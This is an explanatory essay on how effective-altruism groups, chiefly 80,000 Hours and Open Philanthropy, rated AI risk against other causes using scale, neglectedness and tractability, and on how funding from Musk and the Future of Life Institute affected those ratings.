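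Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which they divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems. In a simulated field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. Returns fall more slowly in this model because researchers concentrate on fewer problems as they solve the others. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the number of open problems shrinks like this in real fields, since more research usually seems to raise more questions.

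### Evidence from science and industry

If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow linearly. In the 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, and inferred a law of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt found Rescher's work only after deriving the same law from theory, which makes the agreement somewhat more impressive.

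Drug approvals in the United States fit the same pattern, rising roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially. But anything that made drugs harder to develop over time, such as stricter trial rules, would produce the same pattern even if money had no diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that running out of easy targets might not be the whole explanation.

As evidence from industry, Cotton-Barratt cited the experience curve, the tendency of a product's unit cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Logarithmic returns would explain the curve if firms put effort into learning in proportion to their output, and if improvements multiply, so that two improvements that each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Both assumptions are plausible, but the curve supports the law only if they hold. Cotton-Barratt also cited survey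 evidence that quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, perhaps because people buy essentials such as clean drinking water before luxuries such as mansions.

None of these examples is a philanthropic cause. The closest is medical research, where Cotton-Barratt used the law to estimate tractability from historical data. If resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months, so a doubling of resources would add about 14 months. The calculation credits research with the whole improvement, and it relies on decades of data, which a cause only a few years old doesn't have.

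Young fields may also follow a different curve. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) compared the number of people working in 19th-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. The data confirmed Rescher's principle except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. The relationship also fluctuated a lot. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics instead of first-rate contributors, returns were constant or increasing. Cotton-Barratt cited the study as a limit on the law, but questioned whether the number of first-rate contributors was a good measure of progress.

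AI safety was a very young field when these groups first rated it. If it followed the square-root law, a hundredfold increase in its budget would cut the value of the next dollar tenfold, rather than a hundredfold as under the logarithmic law (1/R). Its small size would then be less of an advantage than the logarithmic law implies, and late donors would find better opportunities. Two disciplines in one century are weak evidence for either conclusion, but they are more relevant to a new research field than experience curves are.

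### Why tractability may matter least

Thomas Kwa (2022) developed Cotton-Barratt's remark about tractability into a fuller argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. In conversations about causes, when one person says that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, the other often replies that A might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thought this reply was a much stronger claim than it sounded.

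Suppose the baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved after one doubling, and important, neglected problems that easy are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would have about a 1% chance per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach 10%. Kwa believed that humanity could do better than that even on very hard problems, such as starting a colony on Mars or solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The tractability of most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline, a total range of about a factor of 100.

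The argument assumes logarithmic returns, and Kwa lists cases where it doesn't apply. Some problems have roughly constant returns, like a pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of hauling depends on the amount of trash. Dividing by current spending makes little sense for these problems, and Kwa recommends multiplying importance by the share of the problem that each dollar solves. Other problems may be impossible even in theory. For others, such as teleportation, nobody has a plan of attack, and Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's explanation that researchers at Bell Labs ignored time travel, teleportation and antigravity for that reason.

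Readers of the post found further exceptions. One called the logarithmic curve essentially an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption to drop as soon as anyone understands the problem. When COVID-19 emerged, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because that sum could never pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance.

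Another reader imagined a high school student trying mathematical problems that take anywhere from 10 hours to more than 100,000 hours to solve, so the hardest take at least 10,000 times as long as the easiest. This example shows how much difficulty varies, but tractability measures only what the next doubling of effort would achieve. Someone replied that a student who has already spent 100 hours on a problem probably has a more than 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, since the student might find some trick. The first reader thought less than 1% was reasonable for a student who had tried every available tool and couldn't learn new ones, but later became less sure. Researchers who can develop new methods seem less likely to get stuck.

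The range of tractability also depends on where people draw the boundary of a problem. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, so someone could say that the world has solved more than 90% of undernourishment. One reader suspected that people avoid such descriptions and define problems so that most of the work always remains, which would make tractability look more uniform than it is. Redefining a problem doesn't change the estimated good done per dollar as long as all three factors use the same definition, because importance per percentage point falls as tractability rises. But it can push tractability outside Kwa's range. The next day's work on a 20-year research project is vastly more tractable if people define the problem as "tomorrow's step" than as "the whole project", even though the work is the same.

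Kwa's argument is therefore best read as a claim about problems of the size that people in effective altruism usually compare. On this view, importance and neglectedness decide most rankings of those problems, and tractability matters only when the ranking is close. 80,000 Hours' rating tables allow importance to vary by a factor of 100 million and neglectedness by a factor of a million, but tractability by only 10,000, which Kwa would reduce to between 100 and 1,000 in practice. Suppose one cause is 1,000 times as important as another and receives a thousandth of the money. Together these give it a millionfold advantage, so even if it is 100 times less tractable, an extra dollar still does 10,000 times as much good there.

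A cause that is enormous and has almost no funding will then rank highly unless someone can show that it is an exception. Two comments on Kwa's post suggest that AI risk might be one. The first cites Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, as saying that almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If the harms and benefits were also of similar size, the expected progress from doubling the resources would be close to zero, well below Kwa's range. The second concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations working on AI safety. Rob Bensinger, a member of its staff, described its view at the time as "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem".

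## What score did AI risk receive, and which factor put it first?

In 2017, 80,000 Hours gave AI risk 27 points out of 36. A few years earlier, it had rated AI risk only as part of a group of dangers, which ranked third on its list. No single factor put AI risk first. Its lead over global health came mostly from neglectedness, and its lead over factory farming came mostly from scale.

### The early ratings from 1 to 5

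80,000 Hours applied its December 2013 framework to eleven causes in a follow-up post, *Which cause is most effective?* A rating of 5 meant very high relative to the other causes, 3 meant average, and 1 meant low.

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritization research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
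| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Improving decision making | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Immigration reform | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Geoengineering research | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Biomedical research | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Economic empowerment in the developing world | 3 | 2 | 2 |

AI came under global catastrophic risks, along with pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids. 80,000 Hours described it as "an unusual view we take seriously" that some of the most significant risks would come from technologies that might emerge this century. Its examples were synthetic biology, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

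The group's main weakness was tractability, because nobody knew which interventions would reduce the risks. Research on the dangers of synthetic biology, for instance, might help someone discover a dangerous use for it. AI alone might have rated even lower, because the more straightforward projects that 80,000 Hours mentioned, such as better disaster management and asteroid tracking, would do little about AI. The group got 5 for uncrowdedness, partly because top foundations spent only 0.1% of their resources on it. It got 4 rather than 5 for importance because 80,000 Hours wasn't sure that tackling the risks directly was the best way to help the long-run future.

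Global health had nearly the opposite scores. It got the only 5 for tractability, because several randomized trials had shown that bed nets reduce malaria at low cost, but it got a 2 for importance.

80,000 Hours warned that the numbers did not correspond to any scale. They add up to 11 for global catastrophic risks and 10 for global health, but the difference means very little because nobody had said how much importance a point of tractability was worth.

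The top two causes were the ones that 80,000 Hours and its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked on. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this might bias it, but said it had chosen the work because it thought those causes were the most promising. That explains the match but gives outsiders no independent reason to trust the ratings.

### Two points for a factor of ten

By 2016, 80,000 Hours was using a scale on which every two points stand for a factor of ten. A problem with 6 points for neglectedness receives a tenth of the resources of a problem with 4. For each factor:

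points = 2 × log₁₀(size of the factor) + a constant

The three scores are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying importance, neglectedness and tractability. An extra worker does about three times as much good on a problem whose total is one point higher, and a thousand times as much on one whose total is six points higher.

Scale runs from 0 to 16, neglectedness from 0 to 12 and solvability from 0 to 8. These are the main columns of the rubrics that 80,000 Hours publishes for assigning the points:

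| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Scale: QALYs saved each year | Neglectedness: annual spending | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | – | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | 1 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | 10 | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100 | 100% |
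| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 1 million | 0.01% |

In 80,000 Hours' scoring, eliminating the risks of both nuclear war and pandemics would earn 16 points for scale, ending extreme poverty 14, curing cancer 12 and identifying all risky asteroids 4. The organization assumes that someone is spending at least $1 million on any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise, so few problems can score above 10 for neglectedness.

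Comparing curing cancer with preventing extinction requires an exchange rate between the two columns for scale. In the rubric, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth as much as saving 100 million QALYs a year, giving the world's poorest 2 billion people another $300 billion of income a year, or adding $10 trillion a year to global output. A dollar of income for the poorest people therefore counts about 33 times as much as a dollar of global output. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $100 trillion of output a year, more than the world economy produced in 2017.

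80,000 Hours calls these rates considered judgment calls and says it doesn't fully explain the reasoning, which is hard to make explicit. It considers the trade-offs between columns extremely uncertain and says its yardsticks are no longer fully up to date. It also changed them in February 2017, when it lowered the value it assigned to economic growth in rich countries and added a separate yardstick for growth in poor ones, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

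If a problem does several kinds of harm, scorers use only the column in which solving it would have the largest effect. That column is extinction risk for AI and QALYs for most health problems, so any comparison between AI and those problems depends on the exchange rate between the two columns.

### How AI risk got 27 points

80,000 Hours published its first profile of AI risk in April 2016. It announced the profile in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), which put total funding for research on the risk at well under $10 million a year. The scores come from a later version by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017).

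Wiblin gave AI risk 15 points for scale, estimating a 1–10% risk that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within the next 100 years. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is about 3.2%, halfway between the rubric's rows for 14 and 16 points. AI risk got 8 points for neglectedness, based on annual funding of $10 million, and 4 for solvability, because Wiblin thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. The three scores add up to 27.

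The same inputs show what 27 points means for one worker. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working directly on the problem. If there were 100, one more would be a hundredth of a doubling and would remove a hundredth of 1% of the risk:

3.2% × 1% × 1/100 ≈ 0.0003%

So each extra worker would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points, or one in 300,000. In 80,000 Hours' table for converting total scores into impact, 28 points means that one worker reduces existential risk by 0.001%. AI risk scored one point less, which divides the impact by about three and gives the same answer. 80,000 Hours calls such figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

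The 1–10% estimate has the least visible support. Wiblin cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Of the 29 who responded, more than half saw a greater than 50% chance that by 2050 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their answers forecast when such machines will arrive but don't show how likely the machines are to cause a catastrophe.

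Wiblin named Bostrom, the donor Jaan Tallinn, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the people he consulted. They knew the subject well, but people who choose to work on a danger or fund such work probably rate it higher than their colleagues do. Wiblin also described the views of several skeptics. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, expected machines to overtake people so gradually, and in so many places, that no single actor would become very powerful.

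Rachel Sadoff, a Harvard student, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that the 10% figure had no citation or explanation and seemed speculative. The criticism is fair, but correcting the figure might not change the ranking much. If the true risk were ten times lower, AI would lose two of its 27 points.

Another problem with the 15 points is that Wiblin estimated the risk of a "serious catastrophe", but the rubric's column is for extinction or an equivalent loss of the future's value. Civilization might recover from a serious catastrophe. If only one in ten such catastrophes were permanent, AI's score for scale would be 13.

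The score for neglectedness has better support, at least as a measure of work intended to reduce the risk. Wiblin expected $9 million to be spent on this work worldwide in 2017. Over 100 times as much went into speeding up the development of machine intelligence, and 26,000 times as much into biomedical research. Sadoff pointed out that heavy spending on building AI doesn't show that $9 million is too little to spend on making it safe, but the score depends only on the $9 million.

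A single score for neglectedness also doesn't distinguish between a lack of money and a lack of people. Wiblin reported that technical research on AI safety had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. An extra researcher was therefore worth more than a donation equal to their salary, so the 27 points apply better to a career in the field than to a donation.

Wiblin had some reasons for optimism about solvability. Recent research had made it clearer how intelligent systems could go wrong, and with so few people in the field, the easiest and most useful discoveries were still available. Even if useful research wasn't possible yet, people could build a community that would be ready when it became possible. But Wiblin wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow, so the 1% is a guess.

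Whether a 1% reduction is a lot depends on what it costs and how large the problem is. Here, it means cutting a 3.2% risk by about 0.03 percentage points for around $10 million a year, which is worth about 30 million QALYs a year at 80,000 Hours' exchange rates. Sadoff considered a 1% reduction so negligible that effective altruists should reconsider whether the work was effective. The better objection is that the true figure could be much lower than 1%, and nobody had the data to show that it wasn't.

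The rubric also makes it hard to score a hopeless problem low enough. Its lowest solvability rating, 0, still stands for solving 0.01% of the problem. The perpetual motion machine might earn 14 points for scale, the same as ending extreme poverty, because it would supply free energy forever, and 10 for neglectedness. Even with 0 for solvability, it would have 24 points, only three fewer than AI risk. The correct multiplier for an impossible problem is zero, which has no logarithm, so the points work only for problems on which some progress is likely.

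The scores also can't represent cases where more work is expected to do harm, because a logarithmic scale can't express a negative effect. Wiblin warned that in AI strategy and policy "it's easy to do more harm than good", for instance by convincing governments that machine intelligence would give them an advantage over their rivals and so encouraging an arms race.

### Where AI's lead came from

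AI risk already had its thousandfold lead over health in the developing world in 2016, before 80,000 Hours redefined solvability, so the new definition can't have put AI first. Effective Altruism Concepts reports that 80,000 Hours fully recommended only three of the ten areas it ranked that year: AI risk, promoting effective altruism and prioritization research. It listed the other seven as "sometimes recommended". Readers could take a quiz to see how the results changed with different assumptions.

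A factor of a thousand equals six points. One can estimate where those points came from using the published rubrics and 80,000 Hours' figures for the rival causes. The results are approximate because some of those figures date from after 2017.

80,000 Hours' *Global health* puts the damage from easily preventable diseases in the least developed countries and India at 200–500 million years of healthy life annually. That gives global health about 13 points for scale, two fewer than AI. Health spending in those countries is about $300 billion a year, above the highest spending level in the rubric, so global health gets 0 for neglectedness, compared with 8 for AI.

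Solvability favors global health. 80,000 Hours calls the problem "highly tractable" but gives no percentage. It says the treatments can, in most cases, provide an extra year of healthy life for under $1,000. At that price, another $300 billion would buy 300 million years, roughly the whole burden. The actual result would be worse because costs would rise and much of the money would go to other treatments. If doubling the spending solved between 10% and 100% of the problem, global health would score 6 to 8 on solvability, compared with 4 for AI.

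The total for global health is then 19 to 21, six to eight points below AI, which fits the thousandfold lead of 2016. AI's lead comes from neglectedness, which adds eight points because AI risk received a tiny fraction of the money that global health did. Scale adds only two points, and solvability subtracts two to four. By 80,000 Hours' own figures, AI risk is about ten times as large a problem as global health and ten to a hundred times harder to make progress on.

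Some of that advantage may come from how people define the two problems. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so fighting malaria looks more pressing than improving global health as a whole. AI risk was a narrow problem, while the $300 billion for global health covers hospitals, salaries and everything else that health systems pay for. A donor who chooses bed nets is funding something much more specific than the average dollar of that spending does.

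The comparison with factory farming is different because AI's lead came from scale. A forum user asked in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k* why 80,000 Hours ranked AI well above factory farming when its verbal ratings of the two looked similar. 80,000 Hours replied that it rated them about equally for neglectedness and solvability but considered AI 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. That difference in scale gives AI a lead of four to six points.

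Spending figures support this reading, though neglectedness may also have played a part. According to 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming*, nonprofits spend less than $200 million a year on the problem, and the total could be as high as $10 billion if it includes commercial investment in substitutes for animal products. A count of only the work aimed directly at the problem would give factory farming around 6 points for neglectedness, two fewer than AI had in 2017. 80,000 Hours repeated the argument from scale in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), which ranked factory farming below dangers, such as AI, with a "single or even double-digit" percentage chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century.

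Someone who gives little weight to the distant future has no reason to accept those four to six points. More than 100 billion animals live on factory farms at any time, and if their suffering counts for much, factory farming may well be the larger problem. But 80,000 Hours notes that a person who values an animal's wellbeing at less than about 0.01–1% of a human's might consider factory farming smaller in scale than problems affecting people today. Whether AI risk ranks above factory farming depends at least as much on ethics as on evidence about AI.

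Other existential risks are closer to AI in scale. In the rubric, eliminating the combined risk of nuclear war and pandemics scores 16 points, one more than AI. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd considers pandemics the larger risk because an engineered one could kill over 90% of the population. If pandemics make up at least half of the combined risk, they score between 15 and 16, so AI has no lead in scale.

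Pandemics did receive far more money than AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* puts spending in the billions of dollars a year, or about $1 billion after adjusting for how well people direct it. That earns 4 points, half of AI's score in 2017. Todd also calls pandemics an unusually solvable problem, which would reduce AI's lead to less than 4 points, too small a lead to be confident about. Wiblin's range for the risk from AI alone spans 2 points, and so does a disagreement about whether doubling the effort would solve 1% or 0.1% of the problem. 80,000 Hours says it has ranked both AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016.

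The only ratings for nuclear war are verbal, so they show that AI led on all three factors but not by how much. The forum question quotes 80,000 Hours as calling the potential impact of nuclear war "large" and that of AI "very large", and as calling nuclear security "not very neglected" and AI "somewhat neglected". Nuclear security also rated slightly lower for tractability.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Smoking in the developing world*, people in developing countries lose around 100 million years of healthy life to smoking each year, and anti-smoking work there receives between $100 million and $1 billion. The problem scores 12 points for scale and 4 to 6 for neglectedness. But 80,000 Hours considers it quite intractable compared with its other priorities, because tobacco companies and others oppose change. It ranks smoking control no higher than basic health care, even though smoking control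 gets several hundred times less money.

The table shows AI's lead over each cause in points, using its 2017 scores.

| AI compared with | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | +2 | +8 | −4 to −2 | +6 to +8 |
| Factory farming | +4 to +6 | 0 to +2 | About 0 | +4 to +8 |
| Pandemics | −1 to 0 | +4 | 0 or below | +4 or less |
| Smoking | +3 | +2 to +4 | 0 or above | +5 or more |

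Solvability did not put AI ahead of any of the first three causes, and at most it slightly lowered AI's standing. This is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's remark that tractability may matter less than the other two factors.

People who shared most of 80,000 Hours' assumptions could still rank the risks differently. Anders Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which helped draw attention to AI risk. In *Best problems to work on?*, Sandberg plotted the 80,000 Hours ratings and then gave a personal list. Among risks to humanity's future, Sandberg put nuclear war first because it seemed the most probable at the time, then biotechnology, then AI. This ranking was for humanity as a whole, and AI might still come first for research groups like the institute, which could do something about its neglect.

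### Counting only people alive today

AI's 15 points for scale partly reflect the value of people not yet born. To show why this matters, Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse to someone who cares only about the present generation, but far worse to someone who also cares about future generations, because civilization recovers after the first. MacAskill later helped coin the name "longtermism" for the view that the welfare of future generations should be one of our most important moral concerns.

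80,000 Hours did not publish a score for AI risk that excludes future people, but we can estimate one roughly from its rubric. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, about 7.5 billion people in 2017, and each would lose an average of 40 years in full health. The total loss would be 300 billion QALYs, so removing a 3.2% risk of it would save about 9.5 billion QALYs in expectation. Over the century that Wiblin's estimate covers, that is 95 million a year, which scores 12 points.

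This estimate is generous because many people now alive will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. If the catastrophe is equally likely in any year, today's population would lose only about a quarter as much, and the score would be closer to 11. It would fall another two points if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity instead of everyone.

With 11 or 12 points for scale and the other two scores unchanged, AI risk would total 23 or 24. Global health would still have 19 to 21, so AI risk would lead by two to five points despite being the smaller problem, and the whole lead would come from neglectedness. If the risk of catastrophe and the benefit of extra work were each ten times lower than Wiblin supposed, AI risk would lose four points and might fall behind global health.

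The result also depends on spreading the benefit over 100 years. The rubric equates a single reduction in extinction risk with a number of QALYs saved each year, but doesn't specify for how many years. If one year of doubled effort reduced the risk permanently, it would be fairer to count the whole benefit in that year, which would add four points. If the effort had to continue for the whole century, the lower score would be right.

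The same arithmetic shows how much weight the rubric gives to future people. It values reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point at a billion QALYs a year, or 100 billion over a century, so extinction is as bad as losing 10 trillion QALYs. This is about 33 times what everyone alive today would lose, and it accounts for the three-point difference between a score of 12 and Wiblin's 15.

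A factor of 33 is small by the standards of longtermism. In Conn's interview with 80,000 Hours staff, one of them saw every reason to think humanity could last another 100 generations on Earth. If each generation mattered as much as the present one, the factor would be about 100, and AI would get 16 points for scale. Todd's deliberately simplified figures assume one generation per century for 100 million years, or a million future generations. A factor of a million would add 12 points instead of three and raise AI's scale score to 24, well above the top of the rubric.

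At that value, AI risk would beat global health on scale alone, even if the two causes received equal funding. Neglectedness matters as much as it does in the 2017 scores only because 80,000 Hours chose a moderate exchange rate. A donor who accepts Todd's figures could largely ignore neglectedness when comparing AI risk with global health, but would still need it to compare AI risk with other existential risks, because valuing the future more raises all their scores equally.

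Leaving future people out also weakens the case for trusting AI's 8 points for neglectedness. The main bad reason for neglect that 80,000 Hours gives is that society greatly undervalues future generations, which could explain why so few people worked on AI risk. But a 3% chance of catastrophe within a century also threatens living voters and officials, who have selfish reasons to prevent it. Someone who counts only the present generation therefore needs another explanation for why almost nobody was funding the work, such as the novelty of the danger or doubts about whether it was real.

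## How did Open Philanthropy come to rate AI risk as neglected?

Open Philanthropy took about two years to decide whether few people worked on AI risk because they had overlooked the danger or because they had looked into it and found no cause for alarm. Its staff thought the field was uncrowded in June 2014, were unsure in March 2015 because Elon Musk had just given it $10 million, and called it highly neglected in May 2016. Their main reservation was about tractability. 80,000 Hours later based its neglectedness score on annual spending, but Open Philanthropy's staff also wanted to know whether other funders would leave good work unfunded.

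### Third on the list in June 2014

Alexander Berger, a GiveWell staff member, published the first ratings in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014). He considered global catastrophic risks as a group and found them important and uncrowded but hard to do anything about.

Berger also gave reasons for the lack of crowding. Insurers and the governments of rich countries, which normally guard against risks, seemed to pay little attention to very unlikely ones. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account, and the rest is spread so widely that nobody has a strong incentive to lobby for it. Tractability looked worse because humanity has little practice with such events and may have to get its response right the first time. A donor would also struggle to tell whether a grant had reduced the risk. Berger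 tentatively concluded that importance and the lack of crowding outweighed the lower tractability.

Within the group, Berger thought dangers that people create were worse than natural ones. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. A species with a 10% chance of dying out every 10,000 years would have had only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of lasting 300,000, so the natural risk is probably much lower than that. Berger acknowledged that this reasoning is suspect, since only survivors are around to do the calculation, but the estimates for particular natural dangers were also low. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe, leaving about a one in 100,000 chance of such an impact in the next century. For new technologies, Berger thought the chance of extreme harm within 50 to 100 years might be 1% or more, which would be at least 1,000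 times the asteroid risk.

Nuclear weapons could do comparable harm, but Berger passed over them because the field was more crowded. American philanthropists spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security and hundreds of millions on climate change. Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions from them.

These figures left out government money. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) in 2012, but Berger still called the cause uncrowded because only one American foundation seemed to be active in it. A philanthropist might also influence how the government used its much larger budget. 80,000 Hours later counted government spending, so pandemics scored much worse for neglectedness on its scale than AI risk, which was uncrowded by either measure.

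Berger's list put biosecurity first, followed by research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter warming) and then AI. Berger wasn't confident that AI belonged above several causes that had missed the list, and expected to spend less on it than on the other two. Most academic AI researchers didn't seem to consider the rapid arrival of powerful autonomous systems a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. But Berger had found no rigorous public assessment in which credible researchers explained why they were unconcerned. It seemed worth paying for one, even if it showed that they were right.

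Karnofsky disagreed in a note he added to the post. He considered the stakes large enough to justify work on AI even with a low probability of success. The staff were trying to find out whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act when action might help. Karnofsky guessed the second, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

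### A conference, a letter and $10 million

The staff had started talking to AI researchers in January 2014 but paused the investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject. The institute was a new, volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston led by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The conference took place in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizing committee included the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. One session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly become far more capable than people, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk spoke at it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence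 Research Institute (MIRI) who had warned about AI for years, sat on the panel. Open Philanthropy sent Howie Lempel, a staff member, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science doctoral student who advised it.

An open letter followed, and over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by January 11, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning.

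The letter was mild. It recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want, and called for avoiding "potential pitfalls". It did not mention extinction or loss of control, though a longer attached document included loss of control among its many topics. The signatories also said that researchers could start on concrete problems right away, which was directly relevant to tractability.

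Four days after the notice about the letter, CSER (2015) announced that Musk, one of its advisers, was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. Most of it would go to technical work, and the Future of Life Institute would award the grants.

### "Unsure of crowdedness"

These events made AI risk look more serious and possibly easier to work on, but they also made it less neglected. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015), published in March, called the conference a "major update". The staff now considered the cause highly important and worthy of investment, but were unsure how crowded it was. They planned to keep in close touch with the Future of Life Institute to see what Musk's money paid for and what it left unfunded.

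A spreadsheet published with the update rated each risk in words. A priority of 1 is the highest.

| Cause | Priority | Risk level | Remaining opportunities for philanthropists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong |
| Geoengineering research and governance | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | High | Highly uncertain |
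| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many |
| Climate change, apart from geoengineering | 4 | Medium-high | Not many |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | 4 | Medium | Few known |
| Asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | Low | Relatively strong |

The last column combines tractability and crowdedness. For AI, the staff gave their goal as "Monitoring cause; unsure of crowdedness", and explained that a major donor had recently entered the field. AI and biosecurity were the only causes with a high risk level, but the staff made hiring a biosecurity specialist their top priority and saw little need for a full-time specialist in AI.

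Karnofsky described this period the following year in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By early 2015, he believed that AI systems might end up with goals that conflicted with human values. But he suspected that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that the cause was no longer promising by the time he saw the case for it.

Musk's gift would have caused less worry if judged only by the dollars it added. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together had about $2.2 million a year, and Musk's $10 million, spread over three years, would raise the total to about $5.5 million. That increase, to two and a half times the earlier total, would lower a cause's score by less than one point on 80,000 Hours' scale. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would still do 40% as much good as before. But a young field may contain only a few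 projects worth funding, and the gift might have paid for all of them.

### What the grant competition found

The Future of Life Institute's first call for proposals gave Open Philanthropy a way to check. The institute had $6 million of Musk's money to award and received about 300 applications, totaling nearly $100 million in requests. That total didn't show how much of the proposed work was good, so Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher at the technology company Baidu and another of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

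Open Philanthropy decided that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the selection panel had judged among the strongest. The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015).

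So Musk's gift had not met all of the field's funding needs, but the gap was much smaller than the $100 million in applications suggests. Open Philanthropy's contribution was about a fifth of the $6 million on offer. Part of the gap arose because the gift released $2 million in each of three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend the whole budget if any projects were shorter than that. Open Philanthropy's staff found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's poll of reviewers had led them to expect. They also thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere.

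The competition may have understated how much funding the field could use. Applicants had little time, and the institute advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. A larger and slower competition might have attracted more strong proposals.

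Open Philanthropy published its investigation of AI risk in August 2015, the same month as the page about the grant. The investigation described a shortage of people as well as money, especially people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

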